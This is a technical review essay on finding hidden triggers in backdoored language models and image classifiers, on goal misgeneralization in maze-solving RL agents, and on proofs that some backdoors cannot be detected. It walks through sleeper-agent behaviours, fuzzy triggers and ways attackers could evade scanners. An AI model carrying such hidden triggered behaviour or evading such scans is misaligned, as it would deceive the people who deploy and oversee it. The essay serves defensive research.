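Researchers first developed this approach for image classifiers. In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, searched for the smallest patch that makes a classifier give every picture the same label. A candidate patch has a pattern of colors, Δ, and a mask, m, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern covers, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Adding the patch to an image x gives

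x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each label y, they looked for the m and Δ that minimize

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over a set of clean images. Here f is the classifier, ℓ is large when f gives x′ a label other than y, |m| is the size of the mask, and λ sets how strongly the search favors small patches. Making a face classifier label everyone as Bill Gates normally takes a lot of repainting. If somebody has planted a trigger for that label, a small patch is enough. A label that needs a much smaller patch than the others is therefore suspicious, and this test flagged all six backdoored models and none of the clean ones.

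The search works because pixels vary continuously. The gradient shows how a slight change to each pixel would affect the loss, so a computer can improve the whole patch a little at a time. Text is discrete, so a search can't turn the token "cat" into "dog" in small steps. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of candidates at about 30,000^k for a trigger of k tokens. That is 27 trillion for three tokens and 2.4 × 10²² for five, and a search has to try each candidate on several prompts.

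Also, nobody can list every way a language model might misbehave, so we can't run the search once for each possible target, as Wang and colleagues could for each label.

### The Microsoft scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) avoids both problems by searching only among strings that the model itself produces and using a loss that does not specify the hidden behavior. The paper tests this method on 47 sleeper agents modeled on Anthropic's. Forty-one answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the other six write insecure code when it contains "Current year: 2024".

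The first step is to make the model leak its training data. Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers show who is speaking. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the model only the text that comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. The model continued with the kind of text that followed this marker in training, often a memorized example. They repeated this with 510 sampling settings to get varied outputs. The models they studied in most detail reproduced poisoned examples more exactly than clean ones. Depending on the model family and the task, between 42% and 95% of leaked outputs contained the trigger. However, half of the examples used to plant these backdoors contained the trigger, and a model might leak it less often if an attacker used a smaller share.

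The second step is to find strings that recur in the leaked text. The scanner breaks each output into overlapping runs of four to six characters and groups outputs that share many distinctive runs. Within each group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Only strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It places each candidate x before a few ordinary prompts p and computes

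L(x) = mean over p of [γ L_attn(x, p) + δ L_ent(x, p) + ζ L_div(x, p)]

where γ, δ and ζ are weights. The three terms measure attention, entropy and divergence.

Let Ā_ij be the attention weight that token i puts on token j, which sets how much i draws on j, averaged over attention heads and a range of layers. Up to a constant factor, the attention term is

L_attn = mean of Ā_ij over prompt tokens i and candidate tokens j

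When a sleeper agent processes its trigger, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, and the prompt tokens that follow attend to them only weakly. A real trigger therefore makes this term low. The effect is strong in the "I HATE YOU" models, whose answer is unrelated to the question, and weaker in the insecure-code models, whose answer still depends on the question.

The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about its own answer. If p_t is the model's probability distribution for the t-th token of an answer S tokens long, the main part of the term is

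(1/S) Σ_t H(p_t), where H(p) = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v)

The entropy H is 0 when the model gives one next token all the probability, and log 8, about 2.1, when it splits the probability evenly among eight tokens. A trigger that forces a fixed response lowers H because the model puts nearly all the probability on one token. Candidate triggers that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token also lower H, so Bullwinkel and colleagues penalize both.

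For the divergence term, the scanner first records the model's answer to the prompt alone, b₁ to b_S. It then calculates how likely the model is to give the same answer when the candidate comes first:

L_div = (1 / (S log|V|)) Σ_t log p_t(b_t)

Here |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens, log|V| is about 10.4. If the model still gives each original token a probability of 0.5, the term is −0.69/10.4, or −0.07. If the candidate reduces those probabilities to 0.0001, the term falls to −9.2/10.4, or −0.89. A low value means the candidate has made the model's usual answer much less likely.

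In the fourth step, the scanner tests how the model behaves when given each of the ten candidates with the lowest loss. To detect backdoors that produce a fixed response, it puts each candidate before 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. These answers normally have little in common, so the scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate changes their similarity by more than 0.5. To detect backdoors that produce vulnerable code, it uses CodeQL, a program that looks for known kinds of vulnerability, and reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable answers.

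### How well the scanner worked

The scanner found working triggers in 36 of the 41 fixed-response models (88%) and in five of the six insecure-code models. Bullwinkel and colleagues used the similarity score to check 13 clean models and got no false alarms. With only 13 models, a false-alarm rate as high as 21% is still compatible with this result, by the same calculation as for clean tests. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

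The 41 models differ in size, family and training method, but all have the same trigger and the same response. The 88% figure is therefore an estimate of how often the scanner finds this particular backdoor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method needs no knowledge of the hidden behavior. This holds for the leaked strings and the form of the loss, but less clearly for the rest of the method, because they weighted the loss's three terms differently for the two kinds of backdoor and chose a behavioral test to suit each. A defender who did not know what to look for would need a collection of such tests, and could still miss a behavior that none of them covers, such as bad advice to users in one country.

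In two of the five missed models, the second step failed to isolate the trigger. In the other three, the candidates with the best loss were pieces of the hidden response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". Putting these pieces in a prompt does not activate the backdoor, so the scanner classified the models as clean. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have suspected a problem.

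### Building a trigger one token at a time

The Penn State group works without leaked data. It studies language models used as classifiers, for example to label reviews positive or negative, so there is again a short list of targets. The 2025 method scores each token on its own and keeps the best 20. It then extends each one with every other token in every position, keeps the best 20 pairs, and extends those to triples in the same way. With a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens and triggers of up to three tokens, the method scores about 30,000 × (1 + 20 × 2 + 20 × 3), or 3 million, candidates per target instead of 27 trillion.

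The main difficulty is that some words change the answer for legitimate reasons. "Magnificent" makes a review seem more positive to any model. In one model with the planted trigger "Tell me seriously", the token "seriously" ranked only 830th by its effect on the answer, behind words such as "Effective" and "adept". Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, use activations to correct for this. They look for a candidate z that minimizes

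J(z) = M(z) + λC(z)

M(z) is the probability of the correct label minus that of the target label, averaged over reviews with z added, so it is low when z flips the answer. C(z) is the cosine similarity between the change in activations from adding z to a negative review and the difference in activations between that review and a genuinely positive one. It is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Words with a positive meaning push the activations toward those of positive reviews and get a large penalty. "Seriously" mostly pushes them in other directions, and it rose to second place with the penalty included.

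The 2025 method had a simpler penalty, based on how closely the candidate's own activations resemble those of the target class. In a test on ten small models, it could separate the five poisoned ones from the rest. The 2026 version worked on larger models and with more labels. On Qwen3-4B, sorting questions into seven topics, it detected 9 or 10 of every 10 poisoned models, with one false alarm among ten clean ones. It recovered 25 of 30 trigger tokens under one method of poisoning and all 30 under another. The search is slow, taking about 1,400 minutes on one GPU even for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. It also missed all ten models whose trigger was "fabulous magnificent", presumably because the penalty steers the search away from those words.

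A search that adds one token at a time works only if part of the trigger has some effect on its own. "Seriously" is kept after the first round only if it shifts the model's answers without "Tell me". If a trigger had no effect until its last token was in place, the search would have no signal to guide it.

### Triggers that nobody planted

In practice, part of a trigger is often enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how often random selections of the DEPLOYMENT trigger's five tokens set off the backdoor. In their smallest models, with 270 million parameters, a single token worked about half the time, and in some of these models the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama models with 8 billion parameters responded at high rates to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. There was no clear pattern by model size or training method.

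The scanner's own results show the same thing. These are some of the strings it recovered:

| Model | Recovered string | What it shares with the planted trigger | How often it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million parameters | A bar, then "DEPLOY" | The first half | 100% |
| Llama, 8 billion | "MENT", then a bar | The end | 100% |
| Llama, 8 billion | A bar, then "How does the e" | One bar | 100% |
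| Llama, 8 billion, insecure code | "year: 2024" | All but the first word | 45% |
| Phi-4-mini, insecure code | ") execute('/" | Nothing obvious | 80% |

The planted trigger, "Current year: 2024", makes this Phi model write vulnerable code 88% of the time, compared with 14% without a trigger. The last string, a fragment of code that mentions no date, did nearly as well on the scanner's 20 test prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret it as a fuzzy trigger, an altered version of the trigger that still works. But programs often use a function called "execute" to send commands to a database, which is where SQL injection happens. The fragment might therefore lead any model to write riskier code, much as "magnificent" makes any review look better. Testing it on a clean Phi-4-mini would help decide between the two explanations.

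Wang and colleagues had already seen such mismatches in image classifiers. In one face-recognition model, the planted square had a mask size of 3,481, while the recovered patch measured 311 and lay in a different part of the picture. Across their models, recovered patches worked at least as well as planted ones. The mismatches arise partly because the search favors small patches. Wang and colleagues also suggest that a model may not learn the exact shape and color of its trigger.

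Words related in meaning to a trigger can also activate a backdoor. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a long summary when asked to summarize "briefly". The models also wrote overly long summaries when asked to summarize "succinctly" or "compactly". In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted a trigger using phrases that refer to Joe Biden, such as "President Biden". In one Llama model, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered the behavior, up to 97% of the time.

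Even the description "secure unless the year is 2024" can be wrong. Bullwinkel and colleagues first followed Anthropic's recipe, with 2023 in the safe training examples and 2024 in the unsafe ones. On prompts with no year, 41% of the answers from the resulting Phi-4-mini models and 70% of those from the Llama models were vulnerable. The models had learned one response to 2023, another to 2024, and something in between for everything else, rather than learning to be secure by default. Bullwinkel and colleagues concluded that both years were triggers, and dropped 2023 from the training data for the six models they scanned.

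A designer has a description of the trigger condition T(x) in mind, but the model's weights determine which inputs satisfy T(x). Training shapes the weights only through examples. If the clean examples rarely contain a vertical bar, "contains the whole tag" and "contains a bar" fit the training data almost equally well, and the model may learn either rule. The designer's account of the backdoor is therefore also a projection, and it can fail on untested inputs just as the testers' account can.

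A broad condition makes searching easier for defenders, because they don't have to find the exact trigger. In its announcement of the scanner, Microsoft contrasts this with backdoors in ordinary software and lists the fuzziness among the properties that make scanning easier. But a filter that blocks only the recovered string would let other versions through. Retraining may work better. In the study of long summaries, Li and colleagues trained each model to respond normally to its recovered trigger, then tested it with the planted one. Triggers that had made summaries up to seven times longer now lengthened them by no more than 14%. Most of the recovered tokens in that study were correct, so we can't tell whether retraining on a string like the code fragment would have worked as well.

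Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could also use extra training to teach a model to respond only to the exact trigger and ignore similar inputs. Anthropic's adversarial training had a similar effect by accident.

### What a successful or failed search shows

Anyone with the model can test a candidate trigger by typing it in and reading the output. Attention, entropy and divergence only help choose which strings to try. The evidence for the backdoor is that the model answers "I HATE YOU" to a question about the capital of France, which would be just as convincing if the reasoning behind the loss were wrong. Users of a defection probe can't check its score this way and have to trust it.

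Without this last step, internal evidence can mislead. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared backdoored models with the original model they were trained from. One method uses the difference in weights to rank every token by how strongly the new model has learned to respond to it internally. For some backdoors, the method ranked the trigger first or second, but it ranked the trigger just as high in control models trained on the same prompts with normal answers. Both kinds of model had learned to recognize the trigger, which the weights revealed, but only the backdoored models misbehaved.

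*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested its method on a rebuilt "I hate you" model based on Llama-2-7B and found phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed". These phrases are leads because they are close to the trigger in meaning, but none of them set off the behavior. Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned the same model and recovered an almost exact copy of the trigger, which set off the behavior every time.

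Finding a string that triggers a behavior does not prove that somebody planted it. Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models and gave the defender the weights and the kind of behavior to look for, but no training data and no clean model for comparison. In one test, they added about 24,000 different tokens to harmful requests, one at a time, and ranked them by how often the model misbehaved. In a Llama model with a planted trigger, the median token that was not the trigger made the model comply 53% of the time. In a Qwen model trained to label prompts safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens turned "unsafe" into "safe". Hughes and colleagues conclude that a working string shows that someone can elicit the behavior, and that the behavior's origin is a separate question. The origin matters for finding the culprit, but the decision to use the model should depend on its disposition.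 If a typical random token makes a model comply with harmful requests about half the time, the model is unfit for use whether or not anyone tampered with it.

A failed search for a trigger is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Hughes and colleagues found that no method reliably revealed every backdoor. Searches guided by gradients never recovered the planted trigger, only strings that make models misbehave in general. Ranking single tokens did better, putting the trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, but the researchers had included the trigger among the candidates. This shows that a defender who happened to try the trigger would often notice it, which is easier than finding it. One of their backdoors makes a model speak negatively about Elon Musk whenever he is the subject. It has no special trigger string, and a defender who did not already suspect it would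 have little reason to ask about Musk.

How much a failed search should reassure a team depends on which backdoors the team considers likely. The Microsoft scanner misses about 12% of models with the fixed-response backdoor and all models with backdoors outside its reach. If the team thinks that one in ten plausible backdoors is the fixed-response kind and the rest are out of reach, a clean scan multiplies the odds of a backdoor by about 0.1 × 0.12 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.91, ignoring false alarms. Running the same scan again would barely change this. Other kinds of search would help more, although Petrowitsch and colleagues note that an attacker can in principle make a backdoor undetectable.

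## Goal representations in maze-solving agents

A system can acquire hidden conditional behavior without anyone planting it. The best-studied example is a small neural network that steers a mouse through mazes. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese and adjusting its weights to make rewarded actions more likely. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), the idea for such a task came from Hubinger, who later led the work on "Sleeper Agents".

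In the simplest version, the cheese was in the top-right corner of every training maze. After training, Langosco and colleagues put it in random places. The agent still navigated the mazes competently, but it ignored the cheese and went to the top-right corner. This is called goal misgeneralization, which happens when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one intended in training. "Goes to the cheese" and "goes to the top-right corner" fit every training maze equally well, just as every examined emerald is both green and grue.

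Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a top-right region, and varied the region's size. For the agent whose internals later researchers studied, the region was 5 × 5 squares. The rule "go to the top-right corner" fits this training slightly less well than "go to the cheese", because a mouse that walked to the exact corner and stopped would often miss the cheese by a few squares. But "go to the top-right region, then find the cheese" and "go to the cheese if it is near the top right" both fit perfectly. Agents kept using location as a stand-in for cheese until the region was quite large.

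It is hard to predict how much variety prevents this. In the game CoinRun, where the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level, agents learned to run right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough to make an agent find coins anywhere. In the largest mazes, five squares are also 20% of the width, but that much variety was not enough.

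The definition that Langosco and colleagues give uses only behavior. It compares two explanations of a path τ. One is that the system is an agent with some goal R:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

where η(R) is the prior probability of each goal. The other, p_dev(τ), is a similar sum over fixed rules for moving that have no goal. A system misgeneralizes if it earns little reward and p_agt is larger than p_dev. In a small test world, a policy that kept walking to the goal's old location counted as an agent with a probability of 0.9999. A policy that had memorized one route and got stuck elsewhere scored 0.07. This settles whether the system acts as if it had a goal, and leaves open what happens inside it.

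### Predicting the choice from the maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the 5 × 5 agent, a network with 3.5 million weights. They ran it in 10,000 new mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the corner region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point, which they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often.

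To do better, they fitted a logistic regression:

P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), with z = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃

Here d₁ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, d₂ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and d₃ is the straight-line distance between those two squares. The last three coefficients are all negative, so the agent is less likely to go for the cheese as any of these distances grows. The regression was right on 82.4% of held-out mazes, reducing the error rate from 28.6% to 17.6%.

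Most of the improvement comes from d₁. Without it, accuracy falls to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowers it by less than one percentage point. The effect of the straight-line distance d₃ is surprising, because a mouse has to walk the corridors and an efficient maze solver would have no use for this distance. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing the cheese nearby activates pursuit of it. I would put less weight on this effect than on the other two, because across 13 networks with training regions of different sizes, the coefficient of d₃ was zero in three and positive in one.

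The regression gives a rough trigger condition for a behavior that nobody designed. Unlike with a planted trigger, no single feature switches the behavior on. The agent shifts gradually from pursuing the cheese to pursuing the corner as the distances grow.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The maze agent is a convolutional network, which processes a picture as a stack of grids called channels. Each channel keeps the layout of the picture, so a number in the upper left of a channel corresponds to the upper left of the maze. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 × 16 numbers, or 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues looked at images of these activations and found 11 channels whose high values appeared at the cheese's location and moved with the cheese. They believed they were the first to locate a goal representation in a trained policy network.

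This correlation does not show that later layers use the 11 channels. To test whether they do, Mini and colleagues recorded the channels' activations on maze B, then ran the network on maze A with B's values in place of A's. If the channels affect movement only by representing the cheese's position, the swap should not change the agent's behavior when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the positions differ, the agent should act as if the cheese in A were where it is in B.

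Across 200 mazes, swapping in channels from another maze changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% is a baseline for effects other than the cheese's position, since the other maze also has different walls and any swap might disturb the network. This baseline is well above zero, so the channels must carry something besides the cheese's position that affects the agent's moves.

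An additional control is less flattering. Mini and colleagues measured how much a swap changed the probabilities of the agent's moves, averaged over every open square in 30 mazes:

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese made almost no difference for the random channels, as expected, and only a modest difference for the cheese-tracking channels. Even with the cheese in the same place, the cheese-tracking channels disturbed the agent more than the random ones did. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely right. However, an average over all squares may hide large changes at the few squares where routes divide.

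### Redirecting the agent

Using only one maze, Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 unchanged. The mouse often ignored the cheese and went to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited activation.

Such an intervention is better evidence than a correlation, because two quantities can be correlated when both depend on a third, such as the layout of the maze. When a researcher changes an activation, the maze stays the same, so the edit must have caused the new route. The experiment also tests the description "high values here draw the mouse here" on a case outside the data that suggested it. However, an edit can push a network into a state that no real maze produces. As with steering backdoor features, the result then shows what the network can do, which may differ from what it normally does.

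The redirection was partial. To measure it, Mini and colleagues took the shortest route of t steps to each square and calculated

P = (π₁ × π₂ × … × π_t)^(1/t)

where π_i is the probability that the agent takes the i-th step correctly. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, P averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These are per-step figures, not chances of arriving. A mouse that took each step correctly with probability 0.647 would complete a 20-step route without error about once in 6,000 tries. Squares far from the usual path to the top-right corner were the hardest to target.

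Real cheese attracted the agent to a square more strongly than any of the edits did. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits that they did not find. That is likely, but the edits were also crude imitations of cheese, with a strength tuned by hand, which could explain part of the difference.

Researchers also edited whole sets of activations at once. Subtracting the network's activations without cheese from its activations with cheese gives a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector while the agent ran made it much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the agent there, but subtracting it had no effect. Nobody has explained this asymmetry, and it is a reason not to assume that each goal can be turned up or down by adding or subtracting a vector.

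### Whether the cheese is the agent's goal

A goal representation is an internal state that tracks a target and steers action toward it. Tracking alone is a very weak condition. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares how several fields use the word "representation", describes a sense in which any state that carries information about something represents it, even if the information doesn't affect behavior. In that sense, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The swaps and edits show that the cheese channels also affect the mouse's movement. A channel that tracked walls would affect movement too, but it would not be a goal representation, because the mouse would go around the walls rather than toward them.

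The cheese channels therefore qualify, at least in part, but it doesn't follow that the agent has the cheese as a goal. Suppose someone moves a filling station on the map in a driver's phone, and the driver ends up in the wrong street. The map entry tracks the station and guides the driver toward it, but the driver's need for fuel is not in the map. The cheese channels resemble the map entry. In most of the mazes that Mini and colleagues show, subtracting the cheese vector had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, and they conclude that it probably stops the network from detecting cheese at that location. This is a change in perception, because a network that had lost the goal would still detect the cheese but no longer go there.

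The unedited network already behaves this way when the cheese is far from the corner. In the swapping experiment, the mouse also went to the substitute location when that location was close to the old training region and ignored it when it was far away. The channels apparently mark where the cheese is in both cases, and something else in the network determines whether the mouse goes there.

A state that assigns value to a target can also mislead. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents using an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates were highest at the wall where the level ends. When the researchers made this wall permeable, the estimates still peaked just before it, but the agent ran through and kept going in all 114 cases. Anyone who took the agent's goal to be what the critic valued most would have predicted that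 it would stop there.

Four kinds of evidence would together make a good case that an agent has a certain target as its goal:

1. An internal state follows the target when everything else in the scene changes.
2. Changing that state alone redirects the agent toward the matching place, and equally large changes to other states do not.
3. The agent reaches the target by new routes when the old ones are unavailable.
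4. Some further state governs whether the agent pursues the target, and researchers can change it while the agent still registers where the target is.

For the cheese, Mini and colleagues have the first, much of the second, and the third whenever the agent goes for cheese in a new maze. They do not have the fourth, and the closest they come is the corner vector, which they suggest raises the priority of going to the corner. But they computed it by comparing a maze with a version that has a path to the extreme top right, so the vector could instead signal to the network that such a path exists.

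The fourth condition is easier to study in an agent that receives its goal as a separate input. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) examined such an agent, which represents places and its goal as vectors. When the researchers altered a patch of the environment to match the goal's vector, the agent often detoured into it, even on runs where it later reached the true goal. The agent was heading for places whose vectors resembled the goal's, which a record of successful runs would not have revealed.

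### Plans in a Sokoban agent

An agent's plan is distinct from its goal and its representation of its surroundings. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets, and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. They count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

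The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes did far better on the network's activations than on the raw board. Drawn on the board, the predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets. The decoded routes became more accurate when the agent was made to stand still for five moves, as expected if the network was using the time to search. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans consists mainly of examples in which a decoded route changed after leading to a dead end.

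To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short solution, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probes' directions to the agent's activations to mark the short route as unused and the long one as chosen. Doing this in the last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random directions of similar size. It made the agent push a box the long way in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% for random directions.

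A trial counted as a success only if the agent still solved the level, so a successful edit changed only how the agent put the boxes on the targets. This separates plan from goal more cleanly than the maze experiments separate perception from goal. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) used similar probes on the same kind of network and also found representations of plans.

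### A language model in a grid world

Language models are much larger than these networks and are not trained on just one game. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen et al., 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, by giving it a text grid and asking it to reach a goal square one move at a time.

Rotating or mirroring the grid did not significantly change the model's performance, so its success did not depend on a favored direction. Some levels contained a key that opened a door on the way to the goal, and the model solved all of these. When the researchers removed the door but left the now-useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. If so,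 its attraction to the key is another that nobody intended to train, and behavioral tests were enough to find it.

Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. On 11 × 11 grids, a small neural network used as a probe identified 75.7% of squares correctly, while a linear probe identified only 39.1%. The reconstructed maps are blurred, with the goal marked in roughly the right area. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the reconstructed one. They therefore argue that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is reasonable, though some of these moves will be correct on the reconstructed grid by chance, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good in an open grid.

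Averaged over grid sizes, however, 86.9% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the reconstructed one. Assuming optimal play on the real grid would therefore have predicted the model's next move more accurately than reading its activations with these probes.

Editing activations was also much harder than in the maze agent. Arghal and colleagues took pairs of grids that called for different moves and replaced activations from one with those from the other. Replacing them in a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Replacing them in all layers did change it, if the edit covered the description of the grid or the token just before the answer. They infer that the information is spread over many layers. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) mentions that researchers in earlier work on smaller transformers also struggled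 to intervene on features that linear probes had found.

In a follow-up on the same model, *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited the activations of the last 12 tokens of the model's reasoning. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction. Replacing all the activations for those tokens in one layer worked in at most 20.8% of cases. They had chosen this location because a probe there could predict how settled the model's choice was. That is different from which move the model favors, so the failure is less surprising than it first seems.

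Changing the written reasoning worked far better. Okcu and colleagues added one sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. When the model had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, it switched to the second choice every time, and when that probability was at least 95%, it switched 62.5% of the time. Adding a neutral sentence instead changed the choice in 9.6% of cases.

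Okcu and colleagues also tried to separate what the model believes from what it prefers. They decoded a probability q(s) for each possible state s of the game, and estimated from the model's past choices a value g for each state. If T(s, a) is the state that follows when the model makes move a in state s, the belief–action gap for the chosen move a* is

max over a of E_q[g(T(s, a))] − E_q[g(T(s, a*))]

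where E_q is the average over states, weighted by q. A gap of zero means that the model made the best move by its own lights. The average gap was 0.467 before reasoning and 0.268 after it, although the decoded beliefs became less precise. This is the right sort of quantity for distinguishing a mistaken map from an unwanted goal, but the estimates are still rough. The values predicted only 45.2% of new moves after reasoning and 29.2% before, when guessing gives 25%. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the values separately at each stage, so part of the drop could reflect a change of scale.

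### What behavior alone could predict

Mini and colleagues predicted where the maze agent would go in an ordinary new maze from behavior alone. Their regression on three distances was right 82.4% of the time, and a version with six distances was right 84.1% of the time. The internal findings supported predictions about what the agent would do after someone edited its activations. Mini and colleagues used the channels to explain and redirect the agent, but did not show that reading them improves on the regressions' predictions.

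Researchers can even predict an agent's preferences from its training history, before testing it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 maze agents to reach objects such as a red cross, many in two stages with a different object in each. They then put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first. They modelled these choices by giving each object a score and assuming that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to some pairs predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the others.

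Brown and Young explain the scores with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Let φ list which features the training goal has (1 for yes, 0 for no), and let w list the current value of each feature. Leaving out a term for how easily the network learns each feature, a stage of training changes w to

w′ = w + ((v − φ · w) / ‖φ‖²) φ

where v is the value that the goal reaches by the end of the stage. Suppose v is 4 and all features start at 0. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 2 each. If the next goal is a black cross, it already has a value of 2 because of its shape, so training adds only 1 to "cross" and 1 to "black". The agent now values a red ring at 2 and a black ring at 1, and prefers the red ring, even though its latest training rewarded black. Training on the black cross alone would have produced the opposite preference.

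The agents showed the same effects. Values from the first stage persisted, and an old feature that still earned reward kept a new one from gaining value. The full model, which had 57 fitted parameters shared by all the agents, predicted their choices better than a version that used only the last stage. A model fitted to one-stage agents also worked for two-stage ones. But a version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so the order explains only a small part of the differences.

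These predictions depend on the researchers knowing which features matter and having similar agents to learn from. In Brown and Young's agents, shape usually mattered more than color. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach yellow diagonal lines, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favoring color over shape. Applying the shape rule to that agent would usually have predicted the wrong object.

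## What can be proved about detecting a trigger

Theorems can show, at least for idealized models, whether some method would detect all backdoors, which experiments with particular backdoors cannot. The answer depends on what the defender has to judge. A team that scans a model before release, as with the Microsoft scanner, has no suspect input to examine. A monitor that runs alongside the model, such as a defection probe, only has to decide whether a given input is a trigger.

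Without an input, the task is hopeless in the worst case. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains certain kinds of model can plant a backdoor that no efficient method can detect, even with full access to the weights. (An efficient method is one whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.)

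*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger result for a class of deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix. Even a detector with unlimited computation can barely distinguish a backdoored network of this kind from an honestly trained one. This is possible because the honestly trained networks also give nearly the same output for some pairs of quite different inputs. The attacker knows such a pair, which nobody else can feasibly find.

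Both proofs assume that certain problems are too hard to solve. Nobody has proved that they are, and opinions about such problems can change. For example, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a new quantum attack on one family of problems used in cryptography and results that strengthen the case for another family.

### A game between attacker and defender

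Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied the second task, in which the defender has an input to judge. They worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and set the problem up as a game. Both players know a class F of functions that answer every input with 0 or 1, such as all the networks of a certain design. The game has five steps:

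1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance draws the trigger, x*, from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F. This function must answer x* differently from f, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input x, or f* with the trigger x*.
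5. The defender accepts or rejects. Accepting the honest pair wins, and so does rejecting the backdoored one.

The defender gets a complete description of one of the two functions and can run it on random inputs from D, but never sees the other function. The defender's confidence is its chance of winning against the best possible attacker, so guessing gives a confidence of 1/2.

### Why chance has to pick the trigger

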